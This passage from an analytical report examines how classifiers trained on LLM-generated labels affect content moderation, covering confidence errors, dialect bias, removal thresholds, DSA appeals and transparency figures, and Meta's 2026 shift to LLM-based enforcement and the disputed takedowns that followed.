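The students trained on LLM labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. Students trained on human labels had confidence above 90% in 2% to 14% of their errors, depending on the model. The share was 11% to 30% for students trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen's. Human reviewers are less likely to catch these errors if a platform sends them only low-confidence cases.

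Hakimi and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the LLM labels because it appeared with every LLM and prompt they tried. However, the classifiers trained on human labels in this comparison had only 3,800 labels, while those trained on LLM labels had more than 24,000. More training data could by itself make a classifier more confident. More consistent labels could also contribute, since one model labelling everything produces fewer contradictory examples than six people who disagree about where hostility begins. Comparing confidence after training on 3,800 labels of each kind would help show whether the difference comes from the source of the labels or the number of them.

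Consistent labels can also make a student model appear to perform better. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports that classifiers of distorted thinking patterns did better when trained on LLM labels than on human ones, and attributes this to the LLM's consistency. But an LLM can be consistently wrong, as with the border comments.

### Other tests on abuse and hate speech

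Training a cyberbullying classifier on LLM labels seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier small enough to run on a child's phone. They used 2,192 WhatsApp messages from role-plays in which groups of pre-adolescents acted out bullying. Experts had marked 30% of the messages harmful. BERT reached 81.5% accuracy when trained on the experts' labels and 79.1% when trained on LLM labels.

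This gap amounts to about 11 of the 439 test messages. BERT scored 79.4% when trained on only half of the expert labels, so an LLM label was roughly half as useful as an expert label here. Accuracy doesn't show whether the extra errors were false alarms or missed bullying. Adding the experts' guidelines to the prompt raised the accuracy of Grok's own labels from 75.9% to 81.3% on the development set but left GPT-4o's at 85.6%.

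Student classifiers did much worse in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025). Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa on labels from two small versions of Qwen2.5, with three billion and seven billion parameters. For film reviews, the LLM labels worked almost as well as human ones. For tweets in which people had separated hate speech from merely offensive language, macro-F1 fell from 75.2 (out of 100) with human labels to 65.2 with the smaller LLM's labels and 56.5 with the larger one's. Accuracy fell less, from 91.1% to 86.9% and 83.9% respectively, because the errors were concentrated in the rare classes.

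Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the LLM and the student did badly on rare classes. If a platform wants to remove content in a rare class, a student that fails to learn that class will undermoderate by letting abuse through.

The students' predictions also varied between training runs. Lu and Smith trained each student five times. Those trained on human labels gave the same prediction every time for 88.5% of the tweets, compared with only 47.4% for those trained on the smaller LLM's labels. The LLMs in this study were small even for 2025, so a platform using a current frontier model should expect better labels.

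In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) trained BERT on seven human-labelled datasets, then added about 46,000 web texts that Qwen2.5-14B had labelled. The average macro-F1 across 16 test sets in four languages rose from 71.6 to 75.2.

Nearly all of the gain came from one English dataset of tweets, where the score rose from 49.4 to 78.4. On the other 15 test sets, the unweighted average fell by about one point, and four of the five German scores fell. The tweet dataset is unusual because 83% of its tweets count as hateful after Dang and colleagues merged "offensive" into "hateful". A student model that flagged more tweets would do well there, but the researchers don't report false-positive rates, so it isn't clear whether that happened.

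Dang and colleagues also trained a very small Llama model (one billion parameters) on the combined labels of four LLMs. It scored 54.8 when trained on human labels alone and between 56.5 and 63.1 when trained on LLM labels alone, depending on how they combined the LLMs' answers. The best method used human-labelled data to learn how far to trust each LLM. It also labelled the fewest texts hateful, 3,122 out of about 240,000, compared with 4,717 when two of the four votes were enough. Its higher score would make sense if many of the extra texts that other methods labelled hateful were not hateful.

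A student can also outperform the LLM that taught it. In a study described by Kath and colleagues, Horych and colleagues trained classifiers to detect biased wording in news articles, using 48,330 labels that combined the votes of several LLMs. The classifiers did about as well as ones trained on expert labels, and scored 5% to 9% higher than the LLMs on a measure of how closely predictions match the true labels. This agrees with the theory that a student does not reproduce some of its teacher's scattered errors. In the TikTok study, by contrast, students trained on GPT-5.2's labels had about the same false-positive rate as the labels themselves.

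### Students trained on human labels

Classifiers can pick up a large bias against African American English from human labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, and used a program to infer each tweet's dialect from its words. One classifier flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans. For the other classifier, which flagged tweets as abusive, the corresponding false-positive rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

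Perspective, which was also trained on crowd labels, showed a similar bias. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95%.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial disparities in classifiers trained on five human-labelled datasets. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second group's. Another labelled 17.8% of the first group's tweets abusive, compared with 8.0% of the second group's.

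Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so some of the gap could in principle reflect a real difference in how abusive they were. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared tweets that contained the same offensive word. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that perfect labels might not remove this bias. One reason is how researchers choose the tweets. The researchers who built the dataset behind the 46.3% figure searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech list, and crowd workers labelled 77% of the results offensive. A classifier built from such data is trained on few harmless tweets that contain those terms, some of which Black speakers use among friends.

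Human labels can also lead classifiers to miss abuse. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs, who tend to rate it as less toxic.

None of the experiments with LLM labels described here tested the student classifiers for dialect bias, so we don't know whether replacing crowd workers with an LLM would reduce or increase that bias.

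How people label text in a dialect also depends on what they know about the author. Sap and colleagues gave crowd workers tweets in African American English and asked whether anyone could find them offensive. Without further information, the workers said yes 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the researchers asked them to consider the author's likely race.

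## From a classifier's score to a removed post

A student classifier only scores posts, and the platform decides what happens at each score. If moderators read every flagged post and clear the harmless ones, over-flagging wastes their time but leaves those posts up. Over-flagging leads to over-removal when software removes posts based on the score alone, or when moderators have too many flags to check properly.

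### Actions and thresholds

A platform can do several things with a high-scoring post besides removing it. The *Digital Services Act* (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, counts demotion, demonetisation, removal and disabling access as content moderation. TikTok (2025) describes removing some content and excluding other content from its For You feed, where the app recommends videos. A platform can also warn the author or queue the post for human review.

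Milder actions justify lower thresholds. Suppose a post has a probability p of breaking the rules. Let H be the harm that an action prevents if the post does break them, and C the harm the action does if the post is harmless. Acting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

If removing a harmless post does four times as much harm as removing a bad one prevents, the threshold for removal is 0.8. If an unnecessary warning does only a quarter of the harm that a deserved one prevents, the threshold for warnings is 0.2. A review queue mainly takes up reviewers' time, so the platform can lower the threshold until the reviewers have as many posts as they can read.

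Platforms are more willing to publicly describe their actions than their thresholds. Roblox says it prefers to remove anything that might break a rule, which amounts to setting C low.

The formula works only if the score is the real probability that the post breaks the rules. A student trained on LLM labels estimates the probability that the LLM would label the post toxic. In the toy example based on Haiku's labels, harmless comments with four or more second-person words would score roughly 0.5, and those with one to three roughly 0.25. A removal threshold of 0.8 would leave them all up, but a warning threshold of 0.2 would warn the people who wrote 39% of the harmless comments.

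### A million posts

Suppose 1% of a million posts break the rules and a classifier catches 80% of those. The number of harmless posts it flags depends on its false-positive rate.

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts flagged | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| All posts flagged | 17,900 | 57,500 |
| Precision | 45% | 14% |

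If software removes everything the classifier flags, most of the removals are mistakes at either rate. Having people review the flags first spares most of the harmless posts, but at 30 seconds a post, it takes about 150 hours for the flags in the first column and 480 hours for those in the second. A platform that pays for only 150 hours has to leave most of the posts flagged in the second column unread or let software decide about them.

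Platforms report much higher precision for their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures eight large platforms reported under the DSA for the second half of 2025. The lowest precision was 86%, for user content on YouTube, and TikTok reported 97.6%. To match TikTok's figure, the classifier in the example above could flag only about 200 harmless posts, or one in 5,000.

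Accuracy reveals little when few posts break the rules. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, although its recall was only 52%. Both figures can be correct if Facebook rounded to whole percentages and no more than about 1% of posts broke the rules, because missing half of those posts would make at most about 0.5% of all decisions wrong.

### What a higher threshold can fix

Raising the threshold works well if a classifier's scores are too high in general. Suppose the classifier that flags 49,500 harmless posts scores most of them just above the threshold. A higher threshold might clear nine in ten of them while lowering recall from 80% to 70%. The classifier would then flag 7,000 rule-breaking posts and 4,950 harmless ones, raising its precision from 14% to 59%.

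Now suppose that 20,000 of the 49,500 are heated but harmless replies, which the classifier scores above most real violations. The same higher threshold clears nine in ten of the other posts but none of these replies. The classifier still flags 22,950 harmless posts, and its precision reaches only 23%. Heated replies now make up 87% of its false positives, up from 40%, so most of the remaining mistakes affect people who are arguing with each other.

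Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier that scores harmless posts above toxic ones, because the order of the scores stays the same. If a harmless reply scores 0.95 and a real insult scores 0.85, any threshold low enough to flag the insult also flags the reply.

Haiku seems to have both problems. On a 5% sample of the articles, Haiku's labels exaggerated the change in toxicity with reply depth by 1.19 percentage points per level. Yue then had Haiku rate each comment from 0 to 100 and counted the highest-rated ones as toxic, choosing the same number as the raters had flagged. This reduced the distortion to 0.39 points, though some of the improvement may come from asking Haiku a different question. Toxicity still appeared to rise with depth, and the bias against "you" remained. Choosing the threshold that agreed best with 500 human labels didn't remove the false rise either.

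### Mistakes that reviewers never see

A platform with few reviewers may send them only the posts that the classifier is unsure about. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a score p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the score is 0.5 and falls to 0.29 at 0.95, so a queue of the highest-entropy posts fills up with scores near 0.5. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* instead used entropy to choose which TikTok comments to have labelled next. Neither this method nor three alternatives reliably beat picking comments at random.

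Suppose a platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.9, sends those between 0.4 and 0.9 to reviewers, and leaves the rest up. A reviewer can clear a harmless reply that scores 0.6, but if the reply scores 0.96, the software removes it without review.

The second reply is more likely when the labelling LLM makes the same mistake consistently, because the student then gives such posts high scores. In the TikTok experiment, the students trained on LLM labels made more of their errors with high confidence than those trained on human labels.

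Retraining on the reviewers' decisions won't help much with these errors, because the reviewers judged only the posts with uncertain scores. If the queue started with the highest scores, reviewers would also see harmless posts that the classifier scored as highly toxic, provided the platform waits for the review before removing anything or checks its removals afterwards.

### Appeals

When software removes a post with high confidence, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at it. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated from official reports that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. TikTok did so in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints and YouTube in 9.6% of 7 million. The total includes shopping sites such as SHEIN, where the rate was 93.5%, so it is weak evidence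 about speech in particular. Over a longer period, the European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions.

These percentages are not error rates, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those affected. Suppose the software in the example removes all 17,900 posts that it flags at a false-positive rate of 1%. If users appeal the removal of 5% of the harmless posts and 2% of the rule-breaking ones, the platform receives 495 justified appeals and 160 unjustified ones. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 76% of the appealed removals but restores only 5% of the posts it wrongly removed.

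TikTok's reversals are hard to reconcile with its reported precision of 97.6%. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms in that half-year. At that precision, about 6.2 million of them would have been mistakes. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, and many people with good reason to complain presumably never did. The mismatch may be partly due to complaints about earlier decisions or about reported posts that TikTok had left up. The precision figure also covers only automated decisions. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that only 2.4% of the actions were wrong.

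Very few people take a dispute further. The DSA lets users go to an independent out-of-court body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. According to Maynard, these bodies received 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. They ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided, perhaps because people with strong cases are more likely to persist.

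These disputes also reveal posts that platforms should have removed. When Appeals Centre Europe (2026), one of the out-of-court bodies, reviewed removals made under rules on restricted goods and services, it disagreed with 65% of them. It also disagreed with 70% of the decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech.

Platforms may stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Some of these people may later have a valid complaint that YouTube won't consider.

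A successful appeal restores one post, but it prevents similar mistakes only if the platform also uses it to correct the classifier. Roblox says it adds these cases to its dataset. The DSA requires platforms to reverse wrong decisions, but not to retrain their classifiers on the corrected cases.

Adding the appealed cases to the training data may not be enough, either. Suppose the data contain 10,000 harmless comments of one kind, and the LLM labelled 51% of them toxic. Just over 200 corrected labels from appeals on similar comments would make "harmless" the more common label. If the LLM labelled 90% of them toxic, it would take more than 8,000. The corrections also come only from people who appeal, so the classifier may keep misjudging comments by people who write differently and rarely appeal.

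### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA doesn't forbid software from removing a post before any person has seen it. Platforms must give the author a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means, and must send a copy to a public database without undue delay. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they must also publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated systems, and very large platforms must report at least every six months. An author can't learn from these disclosures whether an LLM labelled the classifier's training data.

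The law is stricter about complaints, which platforms must decide under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary site, argues that this wording seems to let staff supervise the process without examining every complaint. If that reading is right, a platform could have an LLM draft most decisions, and an LLM that shares the labeller's bias might uphold the same mistakes.

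The Commission has also pressed platforms to make complaining easier. On 30 November 2026, it announced that Meta was now legally bound by its promises to make the complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram more accessible (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the latest six months, and platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Many of these decisions concern unsafe products or consumer information rather than speech. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms.

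TikTok relies on automation much more than the average platform. Social Media Today reports that it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. That is about 98 million automatic removals. If their precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million were mistakes. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

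The 43% is only a rough estimate because platforms fill in the database differently. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, even though it made them almost instantly. If these platforms still report this way, the true share is higher than 43%.

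Even one platform's figures can be hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. It later reported 91.8% for the second half, when the EU's standard reporting format first applied. The drop seems more likely to reflect a change in how TikTok calculated the figure than a loss of accuracy. According to *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission met platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss data quality and the inconsistencies between the reports and the database.

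## The dispute over excessive removal on platforms

People complained about excessive removal long before LLMs labelled any training data. Platforms rarely explain what caused a particular mistake, so it is hard to tell whether LLM labels have added to the problem. Atreja and colleagues warned in 2024 that these labels might do so, citing concerns that Emilio Ferrara had raised a year earlier.

### What Ferrara wrote

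*Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) surveys how LLMs pick up biases and what harm this could do in hiring, lending, content moderation, healthcare and education. In a short entry on moderation, Ferrara claims that systems trained on biased data may suppress some groups while letting harmful posts through. Ferrara also claims that LLMs that moderate posts themselves "might over-moderate or under-moderate" some content, because they may misread nuance, context and cultural differences.

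Ferrara's entry shows that people were already worried about overmoderation, but it is weak support for anything more specific. Ferrara did no experiment on moderation and was as concerned about removing too little as about removing too much. The entry doesn't mention classifiers trained on an LLM's labels. Two of the four works it cites for over- and under-moderation are studies by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, who found racial bias in classifiers trained on human labels.

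Atreja and colleagues therefore made their own inference from human labels to LLM labels. The inference is reasonable, because Ferrara's first claim should hold for biased training data whether humans or LLMs labelled it.

### The case that platforms remove too much

The law can give platforms a reason to remove posts when in doubt. Suppose again that a wrong removal does four times as much harm as a justified one prevents (C = 4 and H = 1), which puts the threshold for removal, C/(C + H), at 0.8. If a new law adds an expected penalty worth 5 for every unlawful post the platform leaves up, H rises to 6 and the threshold falls to 0.4, so the platform removes some posts that are probably lawful. A platform that counted only harm to itself would set the threshold lower still, because it bears the penalty while the post's author bears most of the harm of a wrong removal.

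Legal duties can also lead directly to automation. Meta says the law in a few countries, including Indonesia, obliges it to restrict content automatically and at scale. In the second half of 2024, it restricted more than 84 million items in Indonesia under rules on gambling content, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). These items did not break Meta's own rules, but many may well have been illegal. By the second half of 2025, the worldwide total of such restrictions had fallen to about 27 million, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

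Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, York and McSherry (2026) argue against over-removal in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. They cite the EFF's 2019 work with Witness and Syrian Archive on how automated removal of extremist content affects the documentation of human rights abuses. Footage of an atrocity can look much like propaganda for it. Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody can know how much evidence of serious crimes disappears through such removals.

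The EFF's analysis cites documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. Algorithms meant to detect terrorist content reportedly deleted nonviolent Arabic content wrongly 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, because Arabic speakers could hardly have used Facebook if the algorithms had deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. The documents also showed that Meta missed a lot of hate speech.

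Poor training labels may contribute to such errors. The EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that human annotators had labeled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili inconsistently and inaccurately, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke these languages. An LLM that handled these languages better might improve the labels, though the Bengali experiments suggest that it could also label text erratically.

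In January 2025, Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that automated scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", as EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding action against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of items a day, and at two million a day that rate would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

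FIRE, an American free-speech group, argues that removal can also damage debate among people whose posts stay up. If users think a platform censors their side unfairly, many will move to a smaller one where almost everyone agrees with them, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

### The case that platforms remove too little

In January 2025, Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, especially on immigration and gender, and stopped proactively looking for many less serious violations. Critics included a former Meta employee, who told Platformer that the change could be "a precursor for genocide" (*Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, 2025).

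*Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications, argues that cuts to safety staff are most dangerous where online abuse has turned into persecution offline. It responds to Meta's decision in May 2026 to lay off 8,000 people, including some safety staff. Its figures come from X, where the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that use of derogatory terms for gay men and transgender people rose by 58% and 62% after Elon Musk took over.

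X is an imperfect guide to Meta because Musk also reinstated suspended accounts and sold verification, so the staff cuts may explain only part of the rise. Slur counts also include posts that quote slurs to condemn them or use them affectionately.

After the change, Meta reported acting on 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million for bullying and harassment, down from 7.9 million. EMARKETER reports these declines as signs of a pullback. They don't show how much abuse users saw, because removals fall when a platform relaxes its rules or looks less hard for violations, even if people post as before.

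Prevalence is the share of what users see that breaks the rules. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increase in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, an unusually direct admission that reducing mistaken removals conflicts with limiting harmful content.

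The prevalence of violent content on Facebook had more than doubled again by mid-2026, to 0.20–0.21%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in violence, nudity and bullying largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta attributes the 2026 increase to world events, so looser enforcement should not be blamed for all of the change. Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

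Individual cases suggest that platforms also leave up seriously harmful content. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that her publication, Futurism, found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta left up even after users reported them. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and disagreed with most of them, but people choose which cases to bring to it, so those cases may not be representative.

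People who want more removal also appeal to free expression, arguing that abuse drives its targets out of the conversation. Perspective's definition of toxicity is based on the same idea. FIRE makes a similar argument about censored users leaving. Both arguments could be true of the same platform, and a total count of users or posts would not show which group had left.

Some groups suffer from both kinds of error. The EFF quotes GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, as warning that poorly supervised AI moderation can fail to stop harassment and also suppress legitimate LGBTQ content. Responding to Meta's changes, EFF (2025) welcomed the admission of mistakes and noted reports that some of these mistakes involved heavy censorship of LGBTQ content, but it also wanted a careful fix that would protect marginalised users.

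### How both sides can be right

Critics of over-removal look mainly at the posts a platform took down, and critics of under-removal look mainly at the posts it left up. The first group is concerned with precision and the second with recall, and a classifier can do badly on both.

Suppose users write 1,000 posts that break a platform's rules. The platform removes 400 of them, along with 100 harmless posts, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. It then raises its threshold for removal and removes only 250 of the rule-breaking posts and 25 harmless ones. Mistaken removals fall by 75% and precision rises to 91%, but 750 rule-breaking posts stay up, compared with 600 before.

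Now suppose the platform also changes its rules to allow 300 of the posts it had left up. Of the 750 posts still up, 450 count as violations, down from 600, so the official figures improve. Users still see 150 more posts of the kind they complained about, and anyone who objects to this is mostly objecting to the rule.

Something similar may have happened at Meta. By mid-2025, it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Better precision alone can't easily explain such a large drop. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies that 80% to 90% of removals were correct, and its first published figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram. If the number of removals had stayed the same, cutting the share that were wrong from 20% to 10% would only have halved the mistakes.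 Unless precision improved much more in the US than elsewhere, Meta must also have removed much less content.

This fits the steps Meta described. The company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds for others, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing anything.

By mid-2026, Meta put its precision, the share of content it acted on that broke its rules, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people review samples of that content, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to break ties. The samples contain no posts that Meta left up, so precision doesn't measure how much abuse Meta missed. Social Media Today makes the same complaint about Meta's enforcement figures in general. A removal under a very strict rule also counts as correct if the post broke that rule.

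The same mistakes can look common or rare depending on the denominator. Meta reported that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that these mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The two figures are consistent because Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted. Since nearly all posts are harmless, Meta's false-positive rate must have been below about 0.1%. Haiku's false-positive rate was 18.8% on news comments, under a much broader definition, so Meta is very unlikely to have been removing posts based on labels like Haiku's.

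A platform can wrongly remove a very low share of posts overall and still remove much of one harmless kind. Suppose a platform removes 1% of all posts, and harmless posts about a protest make up one in 10,000. If its software wrongly removed half of the protest posts, the share of all posts removed by mistake would rise by only 0.005 percentage points, and precision would fall by about half a percentage point. Someone organising the protest would reasonably think that the platform was censoring it.

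### Meta's language models in 2026

Meta first used LLMs in ways that could reduce over-removal. By early 2025, it was using them to take posts out of review queues when the models classified the posts, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. It had also begun training LLMs on its Community Standards to judge whether posts violated them, and said these models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas.

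In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement over the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these tools are built on LLMs. Meta said it would rely less on outside contractors, that its rules would not change, and that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

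Meta published good early results. In one test, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the older systems covered about 80 languages. Most of the examples concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, where the rules are clearer than for insults or heated political argument, so they provide little evidence about toxicity moderation.

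By June, LLMs had replaced Meta's human reviewers for about half of review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, takes these figures from the *Financial Times*. The *Financial Times* expected the shift to save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, although Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

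In November, employees told the *Guardian* that the result was a mess. In Harrison Dupré's summary of their complaints, the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. They also said that some teams have lost a third or half of their staff, and one employee had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. Users now have more trouble getting a mistake fixed, even if they know someone at the company.

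Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), bdnews24's summary of the *Guardian* report. The monthly rate rose sixfold, though some of the increase may be because more people know where to report a takedown. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes or what caused them.

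Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. If both figures are right, the systems make fewer mistakes than reviewers while also finding more violations, which raising a threshold can't achieve. Suppose reviewers remove 900 posts correctly and 100 wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the new systems would remove 990 correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90.0% to 91.9%.

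This improvement is small, and it could disappear if Meta uses the cheaper system on more posts. If the AI handled 50% more posts of the same kind, it would wrongly remove about 130, compared with 100 for the reviewers. It would also remove many more posts that do break the rules.

Mistakes can also fall on average while rising for some users. Suppose the reviewers wrongly removed 100 posts, including 10 political posts in Portuguese, and the AI wrongly removed 87, including 30 such posts. Meta could then correctly report 13% fewer mistakes even though wrongful removals of political posts in Portuguese had tripled. Employees' complaints about non-English posts and the company's worldwide average may therefore both be accurate. Meta would have to publish the test results by language and type of content to settle this.

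### Wrongful bans and the autumn elections

Several prominent cases in 2026 added to the suspicion that Meta's AI was removing too much. In March, Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers because Meta thought they had broken its rules on fraud. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the story from the *New York Times*. A week after Hanson appealed, Meta told her it would permanently delete her information and that she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

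Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. If so, these cases are evidence of bad automated moderation but not of bad LLM moderation. Hacking was also a cause in at least one case, that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York. Hackers had taken over her accounts before Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material.

The No Kings coalition, an American protest movement, lost its Instagram account for about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action that promoted early voting. Its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. Wallace points out that the explanation changed overnight, which didn't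 help Meta's credibility. But both explanations concern the account's behaviour, so a classifier that scores text for toxicity would have played no part in either.

Meta also blamed errors in its systems for wrongly taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida. That explanation is too general to show whether the systems reacted to the candidate's words, account activity or something else.

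The dispute in Brazil went to court. On 10 October, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and restricting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. Meta's automatic translation had also turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's.

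Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Bolsonaro's campaign then complained of unfair treatment too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which in its view undermined Meta's explanation.

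That argument isn't decisive, because errors could differ between candidates for several reasons: someone at Meta wanted them to, a classifier had learned to treat certain political words as a warning sign, or the two campaigns used their accounts differently. When Wallace described the case in early November, Lula had won the election with 51.8% of the valid votes, and the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

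### What caused the mistakes

No public evidence in these cases shows that a classifier trained on LLM labels caused a removal. The explanations either suggest other causes or are too vague to identify one.

| Case | Meta's explanation | Likely kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brief doubling of false positives, late 2025 | A bug | Software fault |
| Five accounts in the *New York Times*, 2026 | Older tools | Older automation |
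| No Kings, October 2026 | Rapid posting, then a tool reading profiles | Security system reacting to behaviour |
| Florida Senate candidate, 2026 | Errors in its systems | Unclear |
| Lula's campaign, October 2026 | Technical errors | Unclear |

The first row comes from Meta's report on late 2025, when false positives more than doubled for what the company called a very brief period. Wrongful removals can rise suddenly for reasons unrelated to what a model learned.

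LLM labels could still have contributed to some of the unclear cases. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that "People train the AI" and that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. But people can train a model on labels that an LLM wrote, so the statement doesn't show where the labels come from. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* criticizes the shift to LLM moderation for happening largely without scrutiny or transparency.

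Meta's clearest descriptions are of LLMs that judge posts themselves. If such a model over-flags arguments between users, as Haiku does, it can remove harmless replies even when no student classifier has been trained on its labels. The effect on users would look much the same with either system. However, changing the prompt would change the LLM's decisions at once, while a student would keep making the old mistakes until the platform relabelled the data and retrained it.

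Having fewer reviewers can make any of these problems worse, even if it doesn't cause the original mistake. When a classifier wrongly removes a post, the author loses little if a person restores it within an hour, but a smaller team might not restore it until after an election. The employees' complaints about appeals are therefore consistent with a classifier that makes no more mistakes than before.

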